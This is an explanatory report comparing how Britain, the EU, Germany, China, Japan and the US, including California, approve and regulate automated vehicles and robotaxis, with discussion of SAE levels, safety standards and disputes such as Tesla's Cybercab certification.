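# Ethics and policy frameworks for autonomous vehicles: what regulators require and what the evidence shows

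## Automated driving and who regulates it

An automated vehicle is a road vehicle that can do all the driving itself, at least in some conditions. News reports also call them autonomous, self-driving or driverless. The most familiar are robotaxis, cars with nobody in the driver's seat that passengers hail through a phone app to travel around a city. Companies are also testing automated trucks and delivery vehicles, and a few carmakers have sold private cars that can drive themselves in traffic jams.

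Governments have regulated road traffic for more than a century, mostly by treating the car and the driver separately. One authority sets standards for brakes, lamps and seat belts, while another tests and licenses drivers and withdraws their licenses after enough offenses. Automated vehicles do not fit that division, because equipment now does the driver's work. A brake test does not show whether a car yields to pedestrians, and a half-hour driving exam provides little evidence of how software will perform over millions of miles. Authorities have therefore had to decide again who examines what, and when.

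### The SAE levels

Engineers and lawmakers mostly use the same vocabulary for automated driving, which comes from SAE International, a professional association of engineers. *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), the current version of that vocabulary, sorts driving automation into six levels. Each level specifies which parts of the dynamic driving task fall to the person and which to the system. This task consists of steering, accelerating and braking, watching the road, responding to what happens there, planning maneuvers and signaling, but not choosing a destination or departure time. Each level also specifies who handles the fallback, which means responding when something breaks or the system reaches its limits.

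| Level | Example | Who does the driving | Who copes with a failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Automatic emergency braking, which steps in for a moment | Person | Person |
| 1 | Adaptive cruise control, which keeps the distance to the car ahead while the driver steers | Person, with help | Person |
| 2 | A highway feature that steers and keeps distance at once while the driver watches the road | Person, with more help | Person |
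| 3 | A feature that does all the driving in a freeway traffic jam and calls on the person when the jam clears | System | Person, after an alert |
| 4 | A robotaxi that serves a defined part of a city | System | System |
| 5 | A car that can go wherever a typically skilled human could drive it | System | System |

The most important legal distinction is between Level 2 and Level 3. A Level 2 car may steer and brake for an hour without any correction, but the person in the front seat is still the driver, because the design relies on a human to notice whatever the system misses. *Driving Automation Definitions*, a plain-language explanation of the SAE terms, states, "If you're expected to pay attention, you're still driving." At Level 3 the person may look away from the road. The system does all the driving, and when it nears its limits, it alerts the person and keeps driving for at least several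 seconds while they get ready to take over.

The system's design determines these roles, regardless of how people behave. Someone who reads messages while a Level 2 feature runs is still the driver and is neglecting the job, and someone who falls asleep at Level 3 is still, in SAE's terms, responsible for the fallback.

SAE International describes its levels as technical rather than legal, and the step from Level 2 to Level 3 does not by itself make anyone liable. Lawmakers have attached legal consequences to that step. If the car runs a red light at Level 2 or below, the human is responsible, while at Level 3 or above, responsibility depends on the statute. British law uses the term "user-in-charge" for a person who could take the controls of a self-driving car but need not watch the road, and it makes a company, the "authorised self-driving entity", responsible for how the car drives.

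The scheme is an awkward trigger for legal duties because the maker assigns the level. SAE International holds that no set of tests can conclusively establish a feature's level, since the level expresses what the maker designed the feature to do. A company that presents its product as Level 2 therefore keeps the customer in the role of driver and may stay outside rules that apply only from Level 3 up, however rarely the customer has to step in. The levels also do not rank quality. Airport shuttles on enclosed tracks have run at Level 4 for decades, yet a Level 3 feature for open roads in bad weather is much harder to build.

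### A robotaxi trip, step by step

A robotaxi runs on an automated driving system (ADS), the hardware and software that together do all the driving while switched on. The term covers only Levels 3 to 5, so a Level 2 system, usually called driver assistance, is not an ADS.

A robotaxi app can accept a trip when both ends lie inside the car's operational design domain, meaning the roads, speeds, weather, hours and other conditions in which the maker designed the automated driving system (ADS) to work. The domain may be as narrow as daylight driving on a military base below 25 mph. It may reflect business plans as much as technical limits, since a company can leave out a district that would be unprofitable. Claims about the safety of an ADS apply only within its domain, and a regulator could learn little about its safety in snow from a good record on dry suburban avenues.

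Ten minutes into the trip, the car reaches a street that a road crew closed that afternoon without notice. Nothing has failed, and the street is still within the domain, but the ADS finds no route it can follow. It stops the car and sends a request to the company's operations center, where a staff member looks through the car's cameras and sends back a path around the works. The ADS then drives that path. This is remote assistance, in which a person gives information or advice while the ADS keeps driving. SAE International illustrates the term with almost exactly this case. If the staff member steered and braked over a wireless link, that would be remote driving, which SAE International does not count as automation.

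Remote assistance is routine. In *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, Hubbard (2026) examined the data that Waymo, the largest American robotaxi company, files with a California regulator. From July to September 2026, Waymo's cars in the state made 161,824 stops for remote assistance, about 4 for every 100 rides. "Driverless" means that nobody in the car is driving, but people elsewhere may still help the car.

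If the assistant cannot find a way through either, or if one of the car's computers breaks down, the ADS has to reach a minimal risk condition, a stable stop that lowers the risk of a crash when the trip cannot go on. Ideally the car pulls onto the shoulder and switches on its hazard lights. But SAE International's definition also allows the car to stop in its current lane, where the passenger may be safe but the car may block an ambulance behind it.

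California now has a separate term, vehicle immobilization, for a driverless car that stops in a live traffic lane and stays there until a person retrieves it or drives it away. The California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026), a briefing for legislators, cites San Francisco's December 2025 power cut, when Waymo cars stopped because the traffic signals were out. The cars eventually finished their trips, and Waymo has since updated its software for blackouts.

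At Level 3, the car on the closed street would have alerted the person in the driver's seat, who would then have driven around the works. A safety driver, a trained person who sits in a test vehicle ready to take over, would also have changed the outcome. London's first robotaxi service, which Uber and the British company Wayve opened in September 2026, started with safety drivers. According to the Associated Press' *Robotaxi service debuts on London's busy streets* (2026), a person behind the wheel oversees each trip and can grab the wheel or tap the brakes. A system that its maker designed for Level 4 remains Level 4 during these supervised tests. But a clean record from supervised driving is weaker evidence of how safe the system is, since the record is partly due to the human ready to intervene.

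### Two systems of vehicle law

Before any of this can happen, a car must be allowed on the road, which countries handle in two main ways.

Under type approval, which European countries and Japan use, the manufacturer submits a vehicle type to a public authority before selling it. The authority, usually with the help of a test laboratory, checks the type against the rules and issues a certificate. It later checks that the cars leaving the factory match the approved type. The United States uses self-certification, in which the federal government publishes safety standards and the manufacturer declares that its vehicles meet them and starts selling. Once the cars are on sale, the regulator buys and tests some of them, investigates defects and can force a recall.

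Type approval and self-certification treat new technology very differently. A type-approval authority can approve only what its rules describe, so a carmaker with a novel system has to wait for a rule or win an exemption. Under self-certification, a carmaker can put a system that no standard mentions on the road at once, provided the rest of the car meets existing standards. This is one reason robotaxis with conventional steering wheels and pedals spread in American cities years before European ones. Type approval also produces a file that a public official has examined before the first sale, while under self-certification most of the public evidence comes from cars already on the road.

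Two United Nations treaties link national systems of vehicle regulation. Parties to the 1958 Agreement adopt common UN regulations for vehicles and parts, and each party chooses which of them to apply. A country that applies a regulation must accept the approvals that other parties grant under it, so a headlamp approved in Germany needs no second test in Japan if Japan applies the same regulation. The United States, which does not issue approvals, is not a party.

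Parties to the 1998 Agreement, including the United States, China, Japan and the European Union, negotiate global technical regulations, which set requirements and test methods but leave out approval. A party that votes for a regulation must put it through its domestic rule-making process but does not have to adopt it. China has joined only the 1998 Agreement, even though it checks vehicles before sale under its own national system. A UN text on automated driving can therefore bind the approval authority in Japan but be only a starting point for rules in the United States or China.

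The World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations (WP.29), which meets in Geneva under the UN Economic Commission for Europe, runs both treaties. In June 2026 it adopted the first global rules for automated driving systems, with support from China and the United States as well as Europe and Japan, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles*.

In the European Union, the European Commission prepares the detailed rules for vehicle types, and national authorities such as Germany's Federal Motor Transport Authority test vehicles against them and issue the approvals. An EU approval from one member state normally allows the vehicle type to be sold in all the others. Each country sets its own traffic law, so an approved car may still need a country's permission to run without a driver on particular streets.

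In the United States, regulation of automated driving follows the existing division between federal rules for vehicles and state rules for drivers. The federal National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) writes vehicle standards, collects crash reports from companies that run automated vehicles, and handles investigations and recalls. The states license drivers, register vehicles and write the traffic code. Federal law stops a state from setting its own standard for an aspect of vehicle performance that a federal standard already covers. But states have always decided who may drive, which gives them a claim to decide whether an automated vehicle may drive itself. California requires permits for testing and for commercial service, while other states require much less.

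### Where driverless services run

The United States market is mostly Waymo, owned by Google's parent company, Alphabet. Waymo carried paying passengers in six metropolitan areas in February 2026 and in 15 cities by the end of October, with 15 more planned, according to Hong (2026) in *Waymo’s backers valued it at $126 billion*. It gave 15 million rides in 2025 and more than 400,000 a week by February 2026. In September 2026 it completed 1,528,823 driverless rides in California alone, or roughly 357,000 a week, according to Hubbard.

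Waymo says little about how its cars are distributed across cities. *4 Millionen Fahrten pro Monat?* (Herger, 2026) cites Bloomberg estimates of more than 1,200 cars in San Francisco, more than 900 in Los Angeles and more than 500 in Phoenix. The estimates for Waymo's ten largest markets add up to over 3,600. This is consistent with the total of roughly 4,000 that *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027* (Stumpf, 2026) cites from the news site Semafor. The same report gives Waymo's targets as 8,000 cars by the end of 2026 and 20,000 by the end of 2027. The 2026 target is somewhat doubtful because it would require doubling the fleet in about ten weeks.

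China is the other large market. Baidu's robotaxi service, Apollo Go, was in 30 cities in October 2026, according to 杨 (2026), in *百度Q3财报*, a Chinese news report on the company's third-quarter results. Not all of these cities have driverless service, because the count includes places where Baidu is still testing, such as London. Fully driverless orders in Shenzhen rose by about 170% over the previous quarter, and Baidu doubled its fleet in Dubai, where Apollo Go also runs commercially without drivers. Apollo Go covered about 34 million autonomous kilometers across all its sites in the quarter. Waymo drove about 54 million in California, nearly half of them without a passenger.

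Europe is further behind. The London service still had safety drivers when it opened, and Uber could not say how long approval to remove them would take. AFP's *US robotaxi firm Waymo plans to launch in Germany* (2026) describes an even earlier stage in Germany: mapping the streets and testing with specialist drivers at the wheel.

Regulators are therefore writing rules for cars that already carry over a million passengers a month in some places and carry none without supervision in others. For each rule, one can ask what the authority required, what kind of evidence the requirement was based on, and what that kind of evidence can show. A car's SAE level, for example, is based on the maker's own account of what the system is for. That account is enough to decide which set of rules the car falls under, but it cannot show that the car drives well, and SAE International warns against reading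 the level as a judgment on safety.

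## Approval before use in Europe and Asia

Before carrying passengers, a robotaxi operator in Europe or Asia usually needs one permission for the vehicle and another for the streets where it will run, and often a third for the company itself. Type approval covers only the vehicle. Countries differ in who grants the other permissions and what applicants must show to get them.

### Britain's self-driving test

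Britain has the most detailed scheme, though most of it is not yet in force. Under the *Automated Vehicles Act 2024*, a car first gets type approval like any other, and the Secretary of State for Transport then decides whether to authorize it for automated use. A car that can drive with nobody aboard ready to take control will also need a licensed operator.

Authorization depends on a statutory self-driving test. A vehicle passes if its maker intends a particular feature to let it travel autonomously and it can do so "safely and legally". A car travels autonomously when its equipment is in control and nobody is watching the car or the road, ready to step in immediately. A Level 2 system therefore cannot pass, however well it drives. "Safely" means to an acceptably safe standard, and "legally" means with an acceptably low risk of committing a traffic infraction. Neither definition contains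 a number, so the minister must judge what is acceptable. On safety, the minister must pay particular regard to a published statement of safety principles.

A car passes or fails for particular places and conditions, so the same model might pass for motorways in daylight and fail for a city center in fog. Each authorization must list the locations and circumstances it covers, which gives the operational design domain legal force, and state whether the car needs a user-in-charge. If the car relies on calling that person back to the controls, any lawful user, including a disabled person, must be able to perceive the signal. The car must drive safely while the person gets ready and cope if nobody responds.

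The company behind the car, known as the authorised self-driving entity, must also have a good reputation, sound finances and the competence to keep the vehicle up to the standard of the test for as long as it is in use. The operator has different duties, and the UK government's *Statement of Safety Principles call for evidence*, which opened the debate on the principles in June 2025, gives keeping vehicles roadworthy and responding to breakdowns as examples.

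On paper, the Act makes it harder to keep an authorization than to get one. A car can pass the test even though it will occasionally break a traffic rule, but a single infraction gives the minister grounds to suspend or withdraw the authorization without the company's agreement. The minister may also suspend it on suspicion during an inquiry. Nobody yet knows how readily ministers would use these powers against a large fleet that makes an occasional illegal turn.

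### Ten draft principles

The minister cannot authorize any vehicle until the statement of safety principles takes effect, and both Houses of Parliament must approve it first. The Department for Transport published a draft of ten principles on 17 June 2026 in *Automated vehicles: statement of safety principles consultation* (2026). Under the draft, self-driving vehicles should follow traffic law and the Highway Code, keep control at all times, respond to hazards proactively, adapt to road and weather conditions, and behave predictably. They should improve road safety for all and interact safely with other road users, especially those most at risk, and with the emergency services. They should drive themselves only within their design limits, and their makers should design them for the territory where they will operate.

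Much of this would also suit a human learner. The principle on road safety for all goes further, because under it makers should avoid a disproportionate increase in risk to any group. Extra injuries to cyclists would count against a fleet even if total injuries fell. Under the principle on territory, any human drivers a company compares its cars with should represent unimpaired, attentive and law-abiding British drivers in comparable places, so a good record against average drivers in Phoenix would not be enough.

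The draft describes behavior and does not set a crash rate. The department rejected a suggested numerical standard, such as a fixed percentage fewer collisions than human drivers have, mostly for practical reasons. British pilots will be too small in the short to medium term to give statistically significant results, and problems with some police forces' data make local benchmarks unreliable. The collision rate is also unknown at the time of authorization, because the collisions happen afterwards.

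Examiners can assess how an automated vehicle drives before it enters use. Britain's driving-test agency and its Vehicle Certification Agency (VCA), which handles type approval, have adapted the framework that driving examiners use into a set of competencies for automated vehicles. The Dutch vehicle authority is considering a similar approach for cars that keep themselves in lane. The authority defines a careful and competent driver as one good enough to enter training as a driving examiner.

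The weakest part of the department's case is its claim that if vehicles behave like careful and competent drivers, the fleet as a whole will be as safe as such drivers and road safety will improve. The consultation paper cites no study linking performance in such an assessment to later crash rates. Some respondents to the 2025 call for evidence doubted that simulated or structured tests can reflect uncontrolled traffic at all.

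### Why "careful and competent"

The Act sets the level of safety as equivalent to, or higher than, that of careful and competent human drivers, so ministers could choose between the two. Before the Act, the Law Commissions, the law-reform bodies for England and Wales and for Scotland, consulted on three standards: as safe as a competent and careful driver, as safe as a driver who does not cause an accident through their own fault, and safer overall than the average driver. Respondents agreed that automated vehicles should be safer than human drivers in general, but agreed on little else. In 2022 the commissions recommended that the minister set the standard. When the government at the time proposed "competent and careful", 56% of respondents were in favor and 39% against.

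The 2025 call for evidence drew 80 responses, some of which again argued for a higher standard. The Department for Transport's summary, *Automated vehicles* (2026), records the view that a standard set at the level of human drivers would mean accepting the current number of deaths and serious injuries. Other respondents argued that a machine that is never distracted should have to do better than a person, and that the public will be less forgiving of a machine. There is some evidence for the point about the public in a survey by the research company DG Cities, which, according to the consultation paper, found that a level of safety above careful and competent could significantly increase support for the technology.

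Opponents of a higher standard, including developers, expected it to lead to longer checks, higher costs, fewer companies in the market and a slower rollout. One respondent worried that overcautious cars would make other drivers more aggressive.

Ministers chose equivalence with careful and competent driving. They argue that this is already better than average driving, because the average includes drivers who are drunk, distracted or careless. They add that nobody has defined a measurable higher standard. The draft UN regulation on automated driving systems also uses the careful and competent driver as its standard, and a stricter British rule would put extra demands on developers and so delay cars that the department expects to make roads safer. In support, the department cites Waymo's American crash figures, but cautions that they come from one operator and that results may differ for other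 companies or on British roads.

The chosen standard weakens the argument about measurement because it has the same defect. The department concedes that its call for evidence produced no clear definition of careful and competent driving, and participants in its public workshops found the phrase somewhat ambiguous. The argument about delay is stronger, but it assumes that cars which only just meet the standard would be safer than the traffic they replace. Ministers are relying on that assumption. If it is true, each year spent on a stricter test leads to avoidable deaths, but if the behavioral assessment lets through cars that crash more than expected, the lower standard will cause deaths. The Act requires an annual report on the performance of the whole fleet, which should eventually show whether ministers were right.

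### What the principles leave out

Ministers left two proposed subjects, cyber resilience and explainability, out of the principles because they think other parts of the regime are better suited to both. Explainability means being able to explain clearly why a car acted as it did. Of the 61 respondents who answered a question about the exclusions, 61% agreed with them and 26% disagreed, according to the Department for Transport's summary. Critics replied that type approval is a one-time check, whereas attackers keep adapting, and that the UN rule on vehicle cyber security was written for cars with human drivers. They also argued that people will not trust cars whose behavior nobody can explain, and that without explainability regulators would find it harder to check whether the cars treat different groups fairly.

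The ministers have a reasonable answer on cyber resilience. Companies that apply for driverless pilots already have to show that their vehicles and their own operations are protected against cyber attack, and they must keep reporting incidents once the cars are running. These requirements address much of the objection about one-off checks. The consultation paper refers readers to a separate document for the government's approach to cyber security, but it names no such document for explainability.

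The consultation closed on 9 September 2026. In the ministerial announcement *New consultation on draft statutory statement of safety principles for automated vehicles*, Lightwood (2026) promised to lay the final statement before Parliament in 2027, subject to the outcome of the consultation. The law firm CMS (2026) expects the authorization scheme to be running in the second half of that year. Until then the ten principles are a draft, and no vehicle can receive an authorization under the Act.

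### Britain's pilot permits

Companies can already apply to run driverless pilots on an interim route, which combines older vehicle laws with the part of the 2024 Act that covers passenger services. The Department for Transport's *Self-driving vehicle pilot scheme* (2026) sets out the steps:

1. The VCA issues a vehicle special order, which exempts the car from rules it cannot meet, such as the ban on leaving a vehicle unattended.
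2. The Secretary of State lists the car as capable of safely driving itself, under a statute of 2018.
3. If the car will carry passengers, the company also obtains an automated passenger services permit.

The applicant must submit a safety case showing that the system is free from unreasonable risk and at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver. It must also document its safety management system, insurance and plan for incidents. Officials read the operator's procedures for detecting and handling faults, then watch staff carry them out on site. Remote staff may only advise the car, not steer it. Cars with no driver's seat or manual controls are unlikely to qualify, since the approval rules do not yet allow for them. Officials use the draft UN regulation as a guide for assessing the safety case, the safety management system and most of the requirements for the driving system,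 so British pilots would be an early trial of those parts of the regulation.

The permit requires local consent as well as the government's own safety checks, according to the government's announcement, *Passengers one step closer to booking taxi and bus-style self-driving vehicles* (2026). Applications opened on 22 May 2026. For a taxi-like service, every licensing authority whose area the cars may run in must agree. Wong explains in *The new GB self-driving pilot scheme and Automated Passenger Service Pilot guidance* that an authority has six weeks to give or refuse consent, and that silence counts as consent. A permit lasts at most five years, according to the policy tracker Digital Policy Alert (2026).

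In London, Transport for London must give this consent, but it has no say over whether companies may test automated cars there. The London Assembly's *Who's driving the future of autonomous transport in London?* (2026) found that Transport for London had promised guidance on how it will decide whether to consent but had given no date. The Assembly's transport committee wants the power to license these services transferred to Transport for London. The committee was also not convinced that safety results from American cities will apply to London's roads.

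Popa (2026), in *Why London's first robotaxi still has a driver in the seat*, reports that the Uber and Wayve cars run on ordinary private-hire licenses, which require a licensed driver who stays legally responsible for the whole journey. The service uses neither the pilot route nor the new driverless permit. By early September, no operator in London had finished even the first stage of that permit.

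### Germany

Germany legalized driverless operation three years before Britain passed its Act. Amendments to the German Road Traffic Act took effect in July 2021 and allow Level 4 vehicles on public roads within defined operating areas. The Federal Motor Transport Authority issues an operating permit for the vehicle. The authority responsible under state law then approves the area, which may be a district, a bus route or a stretch of motorway.

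To obtain the vehicle permit, the manufacturer must show that the car can do all the driving in such an area, obey traffic law, recognize its own limits and reach a minimal risk condition by itself. The manufacturer must also supply a risk assessment and prove that the car's electronics are secure against attack. The law forbids the software from weighing human lives by personal characteristics, a rule that draws on the work of an earlier ethics commission.

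Every vehicle must also have a technical supervisor, a person outside the car who can switch off the driving function and approve maneuvers. Suppose a broken-down truck blocks a lane, and the only way past is across a solid line. The car may not cross the line on its own. It must stop safely, propose a way around and send the supervisor the data needed to judge the proposal. Even if the supervisor approves the maneuver, the car must not carry it out if doing so would endanger anyone. One supervisor may look after several cars and need not watch any of them continuously. Waymo's remote assistants do similar work, but in Germany a statute defines the role and its duties.

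The first permissions were narrow, as two German approvals show. In December 2021 the Federal Motor Transport Authority approved a Mercedes-Benz Level 3 system for use in motorway traffic at up to 60 km/h, under the UN rule for automated lane keeping. In November 2022 it approved a driverless parking system from Bosch and Mercedes-Benz for use in one parking garage at Stuttgart airport.

### The European Union

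According to CMS, the EU has built automated driving into its existing vehicle approval system, whereas Britain wrote a separate law for it. The main EU instrument is Implementing Regulation 2022/1426, which the European Commission adopted in August 2022. It covers fully automated vehicles that carry people or goods within a predefined area, run between fixed points on a predefined route, or park themselves in a predefined facility.

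The manufacturer describes the operational design domain, documents its safety concept and safety management system, and supplies evidence from simulation, test tracks and roads. The approval authority audits this material and runs its own tests. The regulation also gives an indicative criterion of one death per ten million hours of operation, based on European accident data, although a manufacturer may justify a different measure. British ministers declined to set a figure of this kind. At an average of 30 km/h, the criterion equals one death in 300 million kilometers. Few companies will have driven close to that far before they apply, so the figure can guide a safety argument, but a test program cannot confirm that a vehicle meets it.

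As adopted, the regulation allowed EU-wide approval only in small series, which for passenger cars meant up to 1,500 vehicles of a type each year. That is enough for pilots in several cities but not for a fleet on the scale Waymo plans for the end of 2027, since registering 20,000 cars of one type would take more than 13 years. In its March 2025 action plan for the car industry, the Commission promised to relax the limit, beginning with automated parking. National law, such as the German rules on operating areas, still governs access to the streets for vehicles with EU approval.

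A carmaker in the EU must show that its automated driving system is safe under vehicle law and makes no separate AI Act filing for it. Article 2(2) of the AI Act exempts high-risk systems in products covered by certain older EU laws, including vehicle type approval, from nearly all of the Act's requirements. The main remaining provision instructs the Commission to take the Act's requirements for high-risk systems into account when it writes future vehicle rules. Reviews of the field often overstate the Act's role. *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (Chen, Chu and colleagues, 2026), for example, describes autonomous vehicles as high-risk AI systems that will be subject to strict conformity assessment and human supervision under the Act. The classification is defensible, but the exemption means that those requirements do not apply directly. The exemption does not cover an ordinary dashboard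 chatbot, because a chatbot is not a safety component.

The same review gives 60 km/h as the EU's limit for Level 3 driving, which is also out of date. Since 2023, the UN rule for automated lane keeping has allowed lane changes and speeds of up to 130 km/h.

### China

Chinese approval runs on two tracks, a national one for car models and a municipal one for robotaxis.

Four Chinese ministries opened a national pilot program in November 2023 for cars with Level 3 and Level 4 functions. A carmaker and the company that will use its cars apply together through the city where the cars will run. The carmaker must then pass product tests and a safety assessment. In December 2025 the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology granted the first Level 3 approvals, to one model from Changan and one from Arcfox, a brand of the state-owned carmaker BAIC. The Changan car may drive itself in congested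 traffic at up to 50 km/h on certain expressways in Chongqing. The Arcfox may do so at up to 80 km/h on certain expressways in Beijing. Only designated fleet companies, not private buyers, could use the function.

Cities had already written their own rules. Shenzhen's, in force since August 2022, allow cars with no driver and no manual controls, but only in areas and on roads that the traffic police designate. Beijing's took effect in April 2025 and cover Level 3 and above. Companies there move from road tests to demonstration service and then to pilot use, and the authorities review safety along the way. This process gives officials local driving data before they widen a permission, but a company may have to build up much of the same record again in the next city.

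A national standard could reduce that duplication. At a January 2026 meeting reported in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), a record of the UN negotiations, China's representative described a national regulation that builds on the draft UN global technical regulation and adds more detailed provisions. China would still approve vehicles under its own system, but manufacturers could expect to prepare much of the same material for Chinese and European officials, including a safety case and a safety management system.

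### Japan

Japan also divides approval between two authorities. The transport ministry approves the automated driving equipment and sets the conditions in which it may operate. Since April 2023, under an amended Road Traffic Act, a company that wants to run a Level 4 service also needs a permit from the prefecture's public safety commission, which oversees the local police. The company submits an operating plan covering the route, hours and emergency arrangements. It must also appoint a supervisor, who may monitor the vehicles remotely.

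The commission consults the transport ministry and the mayors of the municipalities concerned. It checks that the vehicle can drive itself under the plan, that the service will not seriously obstruct other traffic, and that it will benefit local residents. British and German vehicle approval does not require a local benefit, although local authorities in Britain can raise similar concerns when they decide on consent. The requirement suits the services Japan had in mind, many of them in rural areas short of bus drivers. The first permit, in May 2023, went to a small shuttle in Eiheiji, which runs at up to 12 km/h along about two kilometers of a former railway line.

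### The routes compared

In each of these places, the applicant produces most of the safety evidence and an authority checks it. The approval routes differ more in how much say they give local government.

| Jurisdiction | Who approves | Evidence required | Examples of approvals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Britain, pilots | VCA for the exemption, Secretary of State for the listing, driving-test agency for the passenger permit, with local consent | Safety case, safety management system, checks on the operator | No completed driverless permit in London by September 2026 |
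| Britain, full regime from 2027 | Secretary of State | Self-driving test, judged against the safety principles; fitness of the company | None possible yet |
| Germany | Federal Motor Transport Authority for the vehicle, state authority for the area | Ability to do all the driving in the area, risk assessment, technical supervisor | Level 3 Mercedes-Benz (2021); driverless parking in one Stuttgart garage (2022) |
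| European Union | National approval authority, under Regulation 2022/1426 | Safety concept, audit of the safety management system, simulation, track and road tests | Small series only, under the 2022 text |
| China | Industry ministry for the model, city authorities for local operation | Product tests and safety assessment; staged road trials | Two Level 3 models (December 2025); city robotaxi services |
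| Japan | Transport ministry for the equipment, prefectural commission for the service | Operating conditions, operating plan, supervisor, local benefit | Eiheiji shuttle (2023) |

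## Self-certification and state permits in the United States

Self-certification works fairly well for ordinary equipment, because a manufacturer can test a brake or an airbag against a written standard and NHTSA can repeat the test. No such standard exists for automated driving, so federal law doesn't require manufacturers to prove that the software drives well. Some states require that proof themselves, while others require very little.

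### What NHTSA can do without a standard

NHTSA still has one strong power over driving software, which is the recall. A manufacturer must recall any vehicle with a defect that creates an unreasonable risk to safety, whether or not a standard covers the faulty part. The defect can be in how the software drives, such as misjudging the path of a turning bus, and the company usually fixes it with a wireless update. If the company refuses, NHTSA can order the recall, but by then other road users have usually been exposed to the risk.

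The federal government's list of planned rules includes one on ADS performance (2127-AM99), though agencies often miss the dates in the list. In a July 2026 statement quoted in ABC News' *Some robotaxis approved to operate without steering wheels* (2026), NHTSA's administrator, Jonathan Morrison, described the agency's approach as removing barriers, developing guidance and enforcing the law "while we create performance requirements". NHTSA's parent department, the Department of Transportation, has made deregulation an early step since April 2025, when it published a framework that promised fewer regulatory obstacles and wider commercial use alongside safety. Companies are getting relief from old standards before there is a new standard for testing their software.

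### Standards written for a human driver

Many federal standards are written for vehicles with a driver behind the wheel. The brake standard requires a foot control, and the mirror standard specifies what the driver must be able to see. Others cover the gear display and how much of the windshield the wipers clear. A robotaxi with a steering wheel and pedals can meet all of these standards even if nobody touches the controls, but one without them may not comply, however well it drives.

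NHTSA has been rewriting the standards piece by piece. In 2022 it adapted the crash-protection standards to vehicles that have no driver's seat, and in September 2025 it announced changes to the rules on gear displays, windshields and lamps. The lamp standard covers switches and dashboard signals that only a driver would use. In June 2026 the agency proposed letting robotaxis operate without brake pedals. At the end of July, ABC News described the proposal as still pending. Removing the pedal need not weaken braking, since engineers can measure stopping distance just as well when a computer applies the brakes.

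Until a standard changes, a company can ask for an exemption. It generally has to show that its vehicle would be at least as safe as one that complies, and the law caps these exemptions at 2,500 vehicles per manufacturer in any twelve months. In 2020, the delivery company Nuro received the first exemption for an automated vehicle, a small van that carries no people.

Zoox, a robotaxi company owned by Amazon, received its exemption on 30 July 2026. Its box-shaped vehicle has four inward-facing seats and no steering wheel. Zoox had been giving free rides in Las Vegas and San Francisco since 2025, and the exemption lets it charge for them once state and local authorities also agree. According to ABC News, Zoox may deploy up to 2,500 vehicles over the next two years. NHTSA decided only whether the vehicle may depart from the equipment standards, and did not give Zoox permission to drive in any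 particular city.

### The Cybercab dispute

Tesla self-certified the Cybercab, a robotaxi without a conventional steering wheel, pedals or mirrors, instead of requesting an exemption. It told NHTSA that the car met all applicable standards and began commercial service with a small number of Cybercabs in Austin, Texas, on 3 September 2026. NHTSA opened an audit the same day. Its one-page notice of the audit, *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026), puts the number of vehicles at about 1,000. The questions it lists include how far Tesla relied on a judgment that certain standards do not apply to the Cybercab.

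*Tesla Officially Launches Cybercab And Is Immediately Hit With NHTSA Safety Probe* (DaSilva, 2026) reports Tesla's position that the federal rules on manual controls do not bind the car. The position has some merit, because a rule about the driver's foot has no obvious meaning in a car with no driver, and NHTSA has read some standards flexibly before. In a 2016 letter to Google, it agreed to treat the driving software as the "driver" under several standards. But NHTSA said in the same letter that the brake standard plainly requires a foot control and that reinterpretation could not remove that requirement. The brake-pedal proposal of June 2026 also counts against Tesla, because there would be little need for it if the standard already did not apply to such cars. Tesla could answer that NHTSA is only clarifying a rule that never suited them.

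Stan (2026), in *Tesla self-certified the Cybercab. NHTSA is now investigating*, contrasts Tesla with Zoox, which petitioned and got its approval in July. But Zoox had also certified its own vehicle, in 2022, and NHTSA investigated that certification too. The agency closed the case in August 2025, when it granted Zoox an exemption for demonstration rides and Zoox agreed to stop stating that the vehicle met the federal standards.

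Outsiders cannot yet judge whether Tesla's certification was sound. Tesla answered 21 questions from NHTSA, but Rivers (2026) reports in *Tesla Swears Cybercab Meets Federal Safety Standards* that the public version of the reply contains no information. A manufacturer must have a reasonable basis for certifying a vehicle but does not have to publish it. Under type approval, an authority would have seen the company's evidence before the vehicle carried passengers.

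If NHTSA decides that the brake standard does apply, a software update will not solve the problem. Tesla would need to add a pedal, obtain an exemption or wait for the rule to change. Whether the Cybercab complies with the standard is a separate question from how well it drives.

### California's three permits

California requires permission in advance. Its Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) has issued permits for testing with a driver since 2014 and for driverless operation since 2018, and on 28 April 2026 it adopted the largest revision of its permit rules so far.

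The revision first addresses a weakness of the SAE levels, which is that makers assign them to their own cars. California DMV's *Article 3.7. Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* covers cars at Level 3 and above, but the DMV need not accept the maker's label. It may also use demonstrations of the technology, reports from other regulators and media coverage to decide whether a car falls under the rules. The DMV could therefore apply the rules to a car that its maker calls driver assistance.

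A company that wants to run a driverless service has to move through three permits in order.

| Permit | Person in the driver's seat | Test miles needed first, light vehicles | Test miles needed first, heavy vehicles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing with a driver | Trained test driver | None on public roads | None on public roads |
| Driverless testing | Nobody | 50,000 with a test driver | 500,000 with a test driver |
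| Driverless deployment | Nobody | 50,000 more without a driver | 500,000 more without a driver |

Heavy vehicles are those with a weight rating of 10,001 pounds or more. Vehicles that cannot exceed 25 mph need only 10,000 miles at each stage. Before the first stage, the company must test under controlled conditions that resemble the places where it plans to drive, and show that it can pay $5 million in damages. Its test drivers need three years with a valid license and a nearly clean driving record. Members of the public may ride during testing, but the company may not charge them.

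The miles must cover the whole operational design domain, so a company cannot collect them all on one easy road. For trucks, up to 400,000 of the 500,000 miles at each stage may come from other states, as long as the company files the same reports for them that California requires for miles driven in the state. At the rate it drove in the third quarter of 2026, Waymo's California fleet covers 50,000 miles in under four hours, while a newcomer with five cars would need months. Driving that distance can reveal gross faults but provides almost no evidence about rare, severe crashes.

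A company must also apply again to enter a new area, use another type of road, raise its top speed by more than 15 mph, change its hours or add a vehicle model. Each new application requires 25,000 more test miles for light vehicles, or 250,000 for heavy ones, and an updated safety case. Covington, an American law firm, advises manufacturers to allow for the regulator's lead time when they plan technical changes, and says that even a change in the days of operation can require a new application.

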